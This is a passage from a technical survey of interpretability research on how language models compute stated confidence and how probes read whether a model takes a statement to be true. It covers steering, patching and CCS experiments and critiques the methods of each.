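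Stolfo and colleagues tested one of these neurons by giving GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which is easy to predict. When they kept the neuron from rising above its average level in the first passage, the entropy of the predictions (how widely the probability is spread) fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Lowering confidence makes correct predictions slightly worse but avoids a heavy penalty when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. They also found token frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text.

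Both kinds of neuron adjust probabilities at the last step. They don't explain how a model arrives at the number it states when asked how sure it is.

### Confidence computed on request or in advance

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They had the model answer TriviaQA questions. They then gave it each question again with its answer, followed by a newline and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

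The just-in-time hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence at the final colon, by attending to the question and the answer. The cached retrieval hypothesis is that the model has already evaluated the answer by the newline after it, and only retrieves the result at the final colon. The newline is a good place to test this because it comes before the request for a confidence rating, so its hidden state can't depend on that request.

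Kumaran and colleagues first built a steering vector by taking the average hidden state for the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracting the average for the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not reflect a difference in accuracy. Adding the vector at the newline raised the model's stated confidence on other questions, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Steering at the newline worked best in layers 21–25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30–35, as one would expect if information moved from the newline to the colon. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

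Steering shows that a vector can change the rating, but not that the model normally stores its confidence there. Patching tests whether the model's own state at one position carries enough information to produce the rating. The researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the input no longer identified the answer. On 200 questions where the model had been confident, its rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original state at the newline in a single layer, leaving the averaged answer vectors in place. At layer 25, this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. Restoring the final colon's state in late layers recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but this is less informative because the model converts that state directly into the rating.

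Mean ablation tests whether a state is necessary for the confidence rating. It replaces the state with an average over high- and low-confidence questions, which removes what was specific to the current question. Replacing the newline state at layer 25 partly disrupted the ratings, and replacing the state at the final colon disrupted them from about layer 30 onwards.

The newline might still hold a summary of the answer without an evaluation of it. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline states between questions. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence rating on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised the rating on a low-confidence one. The effects were strongest at layer 26. Because any foreign state could disrupt the model, they also swapped states between questions with similar confidence, which did not produce the same shifts.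 The swaps therefore transferred confidence, or something closely tied to it, rather than the content of a particular answer.

Attention blocking traces the route that information takes by setting the attention from one position to another to zero, here across 12 neighbouring layers at a time. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final colon to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30–36. As a control, blocking attention from the colon to the token after the newline changed about 10%. Blocking the colon's attention to the whole question and answer also changed about 10%, which is hard to explain if the colon computes confidence by attending to them. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, in layers 22–28. So information appears to pass from the answer to the newline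 and then to the colon.

The original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon, gave a less clear result. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the tokens in between. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the newline could still attend to the answer, 40% changed. The newline clearly helps, but this suggests that the rating also depends partly on later tokens attending to the answer directly, after the request has begun. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one, which fits these numbers better than their statement that attention blocking rules out just-in-time computation.

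The experiments also leave some doubt about whether the model computes its confidence while answering, because they used answers pasted into a new prompt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the newline state would be identical during the original generation, but this is true only if the preceding text is identical, and the prompt that first produced the answers opened with the confidence instructions. The model's ratings in the two settings had a correlation of 0.63. The experiments do show that the model evaluates an answer labelled as its own before it reads a request to do so.

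The main results also held for a numeric prompt, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, restoring or swapping the newline state still affected the rating, but ablating it had no effect because the model had another copy of the information to use. Probes showed that information about the rating built up along the chain of thought and was about as strong at the last token of that chain as at the newline. Xi and colleagues found their confidence probe most reliable at nearly the same place as that last token, just before the final answer.

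### What the stored state contains

A separate stored confidence signal would be largely unnecessary if stated confidence only repeated the probability of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues compared how well token probabilities and the newline state predicted stated confidence on held-out questions. Six summaries of the token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The newline state explained a further 38%. That figure comes from layer 40, well after layer 25, where the interventions worked best. It also depends on how the probe is fitted, and in another analysis with a different penalty on the probe's weights, the newline state explained about 75%.

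The model generates the first token of its answer directly from its state at the colon just before the answer. Steering, patching and ablating this state did not change the model's stated confidence. The model therefore seems to determine its stated confidence by evaluating the finished answer rather than by reading the signal that produced it.

Stated confidence is a different signal from token probability, but it was slightly worse at predicting which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Some of the extra information at the newline may affect how sure the model sounds but be unrelated to whether it is right. The rating also loses detail because it has only ten classes, most of them seldom used. The 38% measures how well the state predicts the model's stated confidence, and is not direct evidence that the model judges its answers well.

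The experiments also show that probe results alone can be misleading. Probes could decode both stated confidence and correctness from the token after the newline and from tokens in the instructions, but changing the states there had no effect on the rating. A confidence probe at one of these positions might score well while reading a copy that the model never uses.

### Confidence that ignores whether the answer is right

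Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, reach a less favorable conclusion about stated confidence. They studied two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on questions the models had answered wrongly. They then replaced the wrong answer with the right one and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99. They focused on cases where this replacement made confidence drop sharply, and traced which parts of the model accounted for the drop.

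A small set of attention heads and neural-network blocks, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced most of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of that preference. Within each model, largely the same components were involved across three different sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues ran a control experiment to test what these components respond to. In one example, a model had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, who was a politician. The researchers tried several kinds of replacement across such questions and measured how much each changed the gap between the model's scores for high and low confidence numbers.

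| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

In these cases, the model had high confidence in the answer it had given, and that confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd.

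This result may not hold more generally, because Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which the right answer lowered confidence, where they were unlikely to find a mechanism that detects right answers. On questions where the right answer raised confidence, the same method found a different set of components, and none of the top ten were the same. The models may therefore have one mechanism that favours whatever they have already said and another that depends on whether an answer is true.

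Reducing the activity of the overconfidence components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, this steering lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020. Weaker steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), which suggests that the stronger steering was erasing real differences between answers.

### Deciding whether to answer

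Confidence would matter more if it influenced what the model does as well as what it reports. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers first asked the questions without an option to abstain and measured the model's confidence as the calibrated probability of its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

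GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. An extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at about 77% confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. In all four models tested, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention after allowing for token probability, so it evidently influenced behaviour even though it was worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones.

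These results are correlations, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by steering Gemma 3 27B's activations. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

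That division is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. The model picks the option with the highest probability, so this difference is close to a measure of the decision itself. They also built the steering vector by contrasting questions on which the same difference was large or small, so the vector may represent willingness to answer as much as confidence in the answer. The steering result does show that a direction in the hidden states controls the choice, and the confidence measured before the model could abstain gives some reason to connect that direction with confidence.

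In this study, information at the position just before the answer already explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, whereas interventions at the corresponding position in the TriviaQA experiments had no effect. The results probably differ because a multiple-choice prompt contains the candidate answers, so the model can evaluate them before it picks one.

The researchers also told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Raising the threshold made the models abstain more, but they followed it only loosely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although it should have answered. Gemma's ability to follow a threshold depended heavily on the wording. It hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

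A model's apparent confidence depends on the form its answer takes. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, in situations that called for uncertainty, a model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number.

### Noticing and correcting errors

A model that evaluates its finished answer might also detect that the answer is wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own TriviaQA answers, asked whether each was correct and then let it answer again. The model labelled 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

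Gemma's doubts about its wrong answers must have come from information other than token probability. Among those answers, token probability predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.737. The study also argues that a model relying only on the signal that selected its answer could not detect errors, because that signal always favours the selected answer. This doesn't quite follow, because a model might give its best answer a probability of just 30%, which would be reason enough to doubt it.

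Patching again pointed to the newline. Scrambling the answer left the model almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the newline state at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability. Yet ablating the newline alone had no effect. Ablating the last token of the answer did serious damage in early and middle layers, and around layer 27 the damage was worse when the newline was ablated as well. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information, so removing one state can make it look unimportant because the other is still available.

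The newline state also partly predicted which errors the model could fix. In 856 cases, Gemma changed a wrong answer, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence and other output measures, combined, could not predict which new answers were right (AUROC 0.475). A probe at the newline reached 0.614, which is better than guessing but too weak for deciding when to trust a correction. The same test on Qwen 2.5 7B gave 0.774.

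Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at rejecting its own. Some of the supplied answers were easy to reject because they had nothing to do with the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whether an answer was the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) avoids this problem by placing the same answer in either the model's message or the user's. It finds that models are overconfident in their own responses, which agrees with the control experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

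### The gap between stated confidence and accuracy

A model often states the wrong confidence even though its hidden states can predict its accuracy. To explain this, Miao and Ungar (2026) suggest in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the model represents its chance of being right along one direction in activation space and the confidence it will state along another, and that it fails to use the first when it writes its confidence.

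Miao and Ungar tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer, and a probe on the resulting activations predicted how often the model would be right over 50 attempts. Another prompt asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and a second probe predicted the number it would state. They compared the two probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity was below 0.04 in every layer.

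Such a low value is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, and two probes can have very different weights and still give similar readings. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, and removed one set at a time. A probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power after the accuracy directions were removed, and an accuracy probe kept 72–96% after the stated-confidence directions were removed. The two signals are largely separate but still related, since the closest match between the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40.

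This conflicts less with the Gemma results than it seems to, because Gemma rated answers it could see, while Miao and Ungar's smaller models rated their chances of solving a problem before attempting it. Even in Gemma, the stored state was tied to the rating the model would give, and that rating predicted accuracy only moderately well.

The relationship between the directions also changed with the prompt. Using differences between group averages instead of probe weights, Miao and Ungar found a cosine similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a problem interferes with judging it. But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt,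 before the model had written any solution. The reversal therefore can't have come from written reasoning, and the instruction to do both tasks seems to have been enough to cause it.

Steering along the stated-confidence direction raised or lowered the ratings, depending on which way the model was pushed. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45.3 without steering, 18.2 with a strong downward push and 85.8 with a strong upward one. A vector made from mathematics problems also worked on trivia and exam questions. However, Miao and Ungar created the vector by telling the model how confident to be, for example to stay below 20 on most problems, so it might represent compliance with such an instruction as much as any confidence the model forms on its own. Other researchers have found that the effect of steering can reverse during a conversation.

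To correct the ratings, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steered the model until its stated confidence was close to it. On the mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The improvement comes from the probe, because steering makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, much as the self-distillation method of Xi and colleagues does. Anyone with access to the hidden states could read that estimate directly, without steering the model.

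## How do probes read whether a model takes a statement to be true?

Truth probes, unlike confidence probes, can learn from statements written by anyone. Later work has followed three methods from 2022 and 2023. One trains a classifier on labelled statements, another compares two averages, and the third uses no labels. Researchers first tested them on models that are now long out of date, but they were still using all three in 2026, often as baselines for newer methods.

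### Learning from labelled statements

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published a method called SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations. They collected true statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a random wrong value, so that "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" became "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Then they ran each statement through a model and trained a small neural network on the hidden state of the last token:

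p = sigmoid(f(h))

Here f is a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It can combine the numbers in h in more complicated ways than a linear probe, so it doesn't give a single truth direction. The method assumes that the last token carries the relevant information and that true statements on different topics have something in common.

Azaria and Mitchell tested the second assumption by training on five topics and testing on a sixth. With Llama 2-7b, accuracy was highest at the 16th of 32 layers, where it averaged 83% and ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. A model given a few examples and asked to label the statements was only 54% accurate. The same classifier trained on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller model, also got 54%, so the classifier can't have learned much from the wording alone.

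Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same numbers. They then made the task harder. A language model would hardly ever make random errors such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34, so they replaced these with errors that the model found plausible. Accuracy at layer 16 fell from 83% to 74%, or 77% if they also trained the probe on the harder statements.

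Their last test used the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. Even when trained on such answers, the probe was right only 59% of the time. Part of the reason must be that they kept only questions on which about half of ten sampled answers were right. The probe therefore had to separate right from wrong answers to the same questions, and could gain nothing from detecting which questions were hard. The confidence probe of Xi and colleagues also lost much of its advantage under that kind of comparison. Another possible reason is that a model has no settled view for a probe to detect when it answers a question correctly only half the time.

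*LUMOS* (2026) still uses this method to measure what a model has stored from its training data. It attaches each of the four options to a multiple-choice question, scores all four with the probe and picks the highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so the probe doesn't need to be well calibrated.

### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a single direction that separates true from false. They used simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and computed the direction without any training:

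θ = μ_true − μ_false

The two μs are the average hidden states of the true and the false statements. The probe subtracts the overall average from a new hidden state to get h, and its reading is sigmoid(θ·h). This assumes that truth lies along one line and that everything else about the statements averages out.

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, can find a different direction from the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (t + f, f), where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and f is something irrelevant, such as the topic. Subtracting the second number from the first gives t exactly, so logistic regression would find weights proportional to (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to a hidden state raises t by 2 and lowers f by 1, so it changes the topic as well as the truth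 value. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), and adding it changes only t. This makes it better for steering, but it is worse for reading truth because its score, 2(t + f), also varies with the topic.

Marks and Tegmark corrected for this when they tested on statements of the same kind as the training set. They used sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the hidden states vary around their two averages. This is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. They left out the correction for other kinds of statements because the irrelevant features may vary differently there.

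To decide where to probe, researchers patched hidden states between two prompts, one ending in a true statement about Toronto and the other in a false statement about Chicago. In LLaMA-2-13B, the hidden states at the end of the statement, including its full stop, affected whether the model labelled it true. Gemma's evaluation of its own answers appeared in a similar place, at the newline after the answer.

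Some of the directions carried over to very different material. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish–English word translations with more than 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of statements like this, so the hidden states contain information about truth as well as plausibility.

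The steering results are harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the hidden states of false translations and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (treated like real true statements). When both methods were trained on city statements and their negations, the difference between averages scored 0.85 in the 13B model and logistic regression scored 0.33. The gap was smaller in the 70B model, where they scored 0.81 and 0.61. But a difference between averages taken from likely and unlikely text with no factual content scored 0.70 in the 13B model, more than any direction from logistic regression, so a direction can evidently change what a model labels as true without being a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this score, though truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated among the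 translations.

Bürger and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 by adding a second direction that represents whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that their classifier reached 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, on a test set of clear truths and lies.

### Searching for truth without labels

People can only label statements for a probe's training if they already know the answers. If a model represented a fact that people didn't know, a probe trained on human labels might track human opinion instead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and assumes that few other features of a model's activations follow the same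 pattern.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the probabilities sum to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

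| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final reading is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the third row. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't show which end of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the labels. They also described a way to avoid using the labels in principle.

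Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model outputs a false one came mainly from a single model.

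Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the central assumption is wrong because consistency can't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, or whether a linear probe could express it.

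Their experiments showed that training does find them. They took prompts asking whether a movie review was positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS did no better than chance at judging the reviews, and in many runs it predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probe learned Alice's opinion. The review's sentiment was still present in the activations, but less prominent.

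CCS therefore seems to find the most prominent feature, which in the original datasets was often the right answer. The performance of principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the largest source of variation, supports this. The technique has no consistency requirement, but Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate by Emmons that it works 97–98% as well as CCS on the original data.

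Later work tried to repair the method. EleutherAI, a research group, found that the method's results varied widely between runs, datasets and models, and proposed a replacement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses cases in which some other feature is more prominent than knowledge. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to harmful and harmless statements in 16 models. It also measures whether the readings contradict each other, for example when the probe accepts both "Women are too emotional to lead" and a statement that women are effective leaders. Consistency on such pairs could also come from a feature for social acceptability, so Farquhar and colleagues' objection still applies.

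### True, false or neither

These methods divide statements into true and false, but a model may have no information either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it as false. They call a statement true for a model if what the model has learned gives the statement enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and neither if neither has enough.

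A two-way probe doesn't necessarily place undecided statements in the middle of its scale, because training on true and false statements doesn't control where unfamiliar ones fall. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this by letting two-way probes label a statement "neither" when the result was too uncertain to choose true or false. The test statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", about which a model can't have learned anything. The probes often classified them confidently as true or false.

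Their own probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), has a separate direction for each of the three classes. It also drops the assumption that the last token carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia" appears, and later tokens may not preserve all the information. The probe therefore treats a sentence as a bag of tokens with one label for the whole bag. To build the "true" direction, for example, training goes through three steps:

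1. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, learns to separate bags of true statements from all other bags. It only needs some tokens in each true statement to stand out.
2. The method scores every token in the true statements and marks the highest-scoring ones as positive, but only if they belong to the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia". It marks all the others as negative.
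3. A second support vector machine trains on these individual tokens, ignoring which sentence they came from.

The same steps produce the "false" and "neither" directions. A final step rescales the three scores and converts them into probabilities that sum to one. For example, rescaled scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither become probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

How a probe pools activations across tokens can greatly affect its accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict which multiple-choice answer DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give. A probe that learned which tokens to attend to was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe. However, these probes predicted the model's final answer rather than whether a statement was true.

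sAwMIL abstains by means of conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of plausible ones. Suppose a researcher wants the set to contain the right label 90% of the time. The researcher runs the probe on labelled statements kept out of training and notes the probability it gives to each right label. If 90% of those probabilities are at least 0.3, the set for a new statement includes every label with a probability of 0.3 or more. The example above would get the set {true}. A statement with probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 would get {true, neither}, which means that the probe can't decide. With a stricter cutoff, a set can also be empty, a sign that the statement is unlike anything the probe has seen.

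The 90% guarantee holds only on average and for statements like those used to set the cutoff. It also applies to the label researchers gave the statement, which may differ from what the model takes to be true. If a model firmly placed Bissau in Congo, the procedure would still count "false" as the right label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for treating human labels as a record of what the model knows, but their own method only partly avoids this problem.

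The comparison covered 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-way probes did moderately well at the last token but much worse on whole sentences, and they transferred poorly between subjects. Prompting worked better than the two-way probes in some settings, but models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for instance, labeled too many statements false. sAwMIL remained accurate on whole sentences and transferred best.

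The two-way probes were trained without any "neither" statements, so their poor results are partly due to how the comparison was set up. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary support vector machine trained on all three classes, which did about as well as sAwMIL at the last token but worse on whole sentences and new subjects. Adding the third class therefore seems to account for most of the gain at the last token, while the pooling makes the probe more robust.

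Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models just before the deciding word, after "The city of Riga is in", and compared the change in the probability of the right continuation with the change for a random one. On their scale, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for the probe of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.155 for the difference between averages. Marks and Tegmark had found the difference between averages the most effective for steering, but they tested it on a different task, in which the model labels a finished statement.

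The study concludes that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites, because the "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite. The training setup could produce this result by itself. Suppose a model represents truth and falsehood as exact opposites along one axis, and familiar and invented names along another. The "true" direction has to separate true statements from both false ones and ones with invented names, so it points towards truth and familiarity. For the same reason, the "false" direction points towards falsehood and familiarity. The two directions then share a familiarity component, so they aren't opposites even though the model represents truth and falsehood as opposites. Statements with familiar words and an unknown truth value, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even", would help to separate the effect of an unknown truth value from the effect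 of an unfamiliar name.

### Does a larger score mean a stronger belief?

A statement's distance from a probe's boundary does not by itself show how strongly the model believes the statement, because the apparent confidence depends on the scale of the probe's scores. Suppose two statements have scores of 4 and 1. The sigmoid function turns these into 0.98 and 0.73, which suggests that the model is almost certain of the first and fairly sure of the second. Dividing both scores by 4 changes the results to 0.73 and 0.56, so the model seems fairly sure of the first and nearly undecided about the second. The model itself has not changed, and the probe still ranks the statements in the same order and puts both on the "true" side.

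Such differences in scale arise easily. Suppose the probe uses the uncorrected difference between averages, and the hidden states at another layer have the same arrangement but are half as large. Then θ is also half as large, and every score θ·h is a quarter as large. In logistic regression, whenever a probe can separate its training examples perfectly, doubling all its weights reduces the penalty further. The size of the scores then depends on how strongly the researcher discourages large weights and when training stops. Comparing raw scores is therefore a poor way to judge which of two models, or two layers of one model, holds a belief more firmly.

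Calibration can convert a probe's scores into probabilities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, does this with Platt scaling on the outputs of a support vector machine. The resulting probabilities match how often the statements are true, but they measure how strongly the model believes a statement only if it holds beliefs more firmly where it is more often right.

The scale can also fail to carry over to new text. When Azaria and Mitchell applied their classifier to sentences written by the model OPT-6.7b, the best cutoff between true and false was about 0.87 instead of 0.5. Using the higher cutoff raised accuracy at the last layer from 62% to 71%. A sentence that scored 0.8, which looks like a fairly firm belief, was therefore better classed as false.

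Even the order of the scores can mislead. In the toy example with two numbers, the difference between averages gives a score of 2(t + f). Two true statements with f equal to 0 and 1 score 2 and 4, only because their topics differ. Scores near the boundary are also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that 0.5 could mean that the model is undecided or that the probe is bad at telling true from false. Sadiekh and colleagues warn that CCS scores aren't probabilities in the usual sense, since the scores for contradictory statements may not sum to one, although CCS training aims for that.

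Dies and colleagues used a separate set of statements to adjust their probe's probabilities before treating them as a measure of strength. This addresses the scale of the probabilities but not the influence of irrelevant features. A stronger case would need evidence from outside the probe, such as the model giving higher-scoring statements more consistently when asked about them in different ways.

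### Truth probes and the standards for belief

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested truth probes against all four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a belief. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads, which run in parallel within each layer.

| Standard | What Mendozza and Søgaard examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
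| Accuracy | Whether probes separate true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Use | Whether steering along a probe's direction changes behaviour | Reliable changes |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Whether truth directions agree across subjects | Consistent after training on diverse data |

The result on use is weaker evidence for belief than it looks, because Marks and Tegmark could also change a model's judgements with a direction taken from text that made no factual claims. The result on uniformity depends on the probe's training data. A direction trained on several subjects might work on all of them but fail on a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein note that whether a model meets the standard of uniformity depends on the decoding method.

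A model whose probe readings are only moderately coherent could still have beliefs, since people also hold beliefs that conflict. But the readings are harder to use. If a probe gives 0.8 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, there is no obvious single number to report as the model's degree of belief. The inconsistency could come from the model or from the probe's calibration, and we can't tell which from the two readings alone.

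*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes on single attention heads consistently did better than probes on whole layers, perhaps because a head's output contains less unrelated information. However, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads to choose from, so choosing the head on one set of data and testing it on another matters even more than it does for layers.

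Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts. Their example is minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a system. On that view, the evidence from steering matters more than the probe's accuracy.

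## Does the reading hold when statements are reworded or the truth category is redrawn?

By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence, a truth probe's reading should not depend on how a statement is worded. Researchers test this by rewording statements, keeping the underlying facts the same, and checking whether a probe can still separate true statements from false ones. They have also kept the wording, changed which statements count as true, retrained the probe, and checked whether it still accepts the real truths it accepted before. Rewording changes the model's hidden states because the model reads different text, while relabelling changes only the probe.

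How to interpret a probe's failure on reworded text depends on whether researchers retrain the probe. They can train it once and apply it unchanged to every version of the text (a frozen probe) or retrain it on each version (a refitted probe). A frozen probe can fail just because the model represents the same information along a different direction. If a refitted probe also fails, the information has become harder to find, at least in the layer the probe reads.

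### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not". They trained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, on hidden states from LLaMA 30b and tested it, without further training, on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training. Then they negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

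| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy across three late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Six other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | The same six topics | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All seven topics, plus 550 negated statements about companies | 53–60% |

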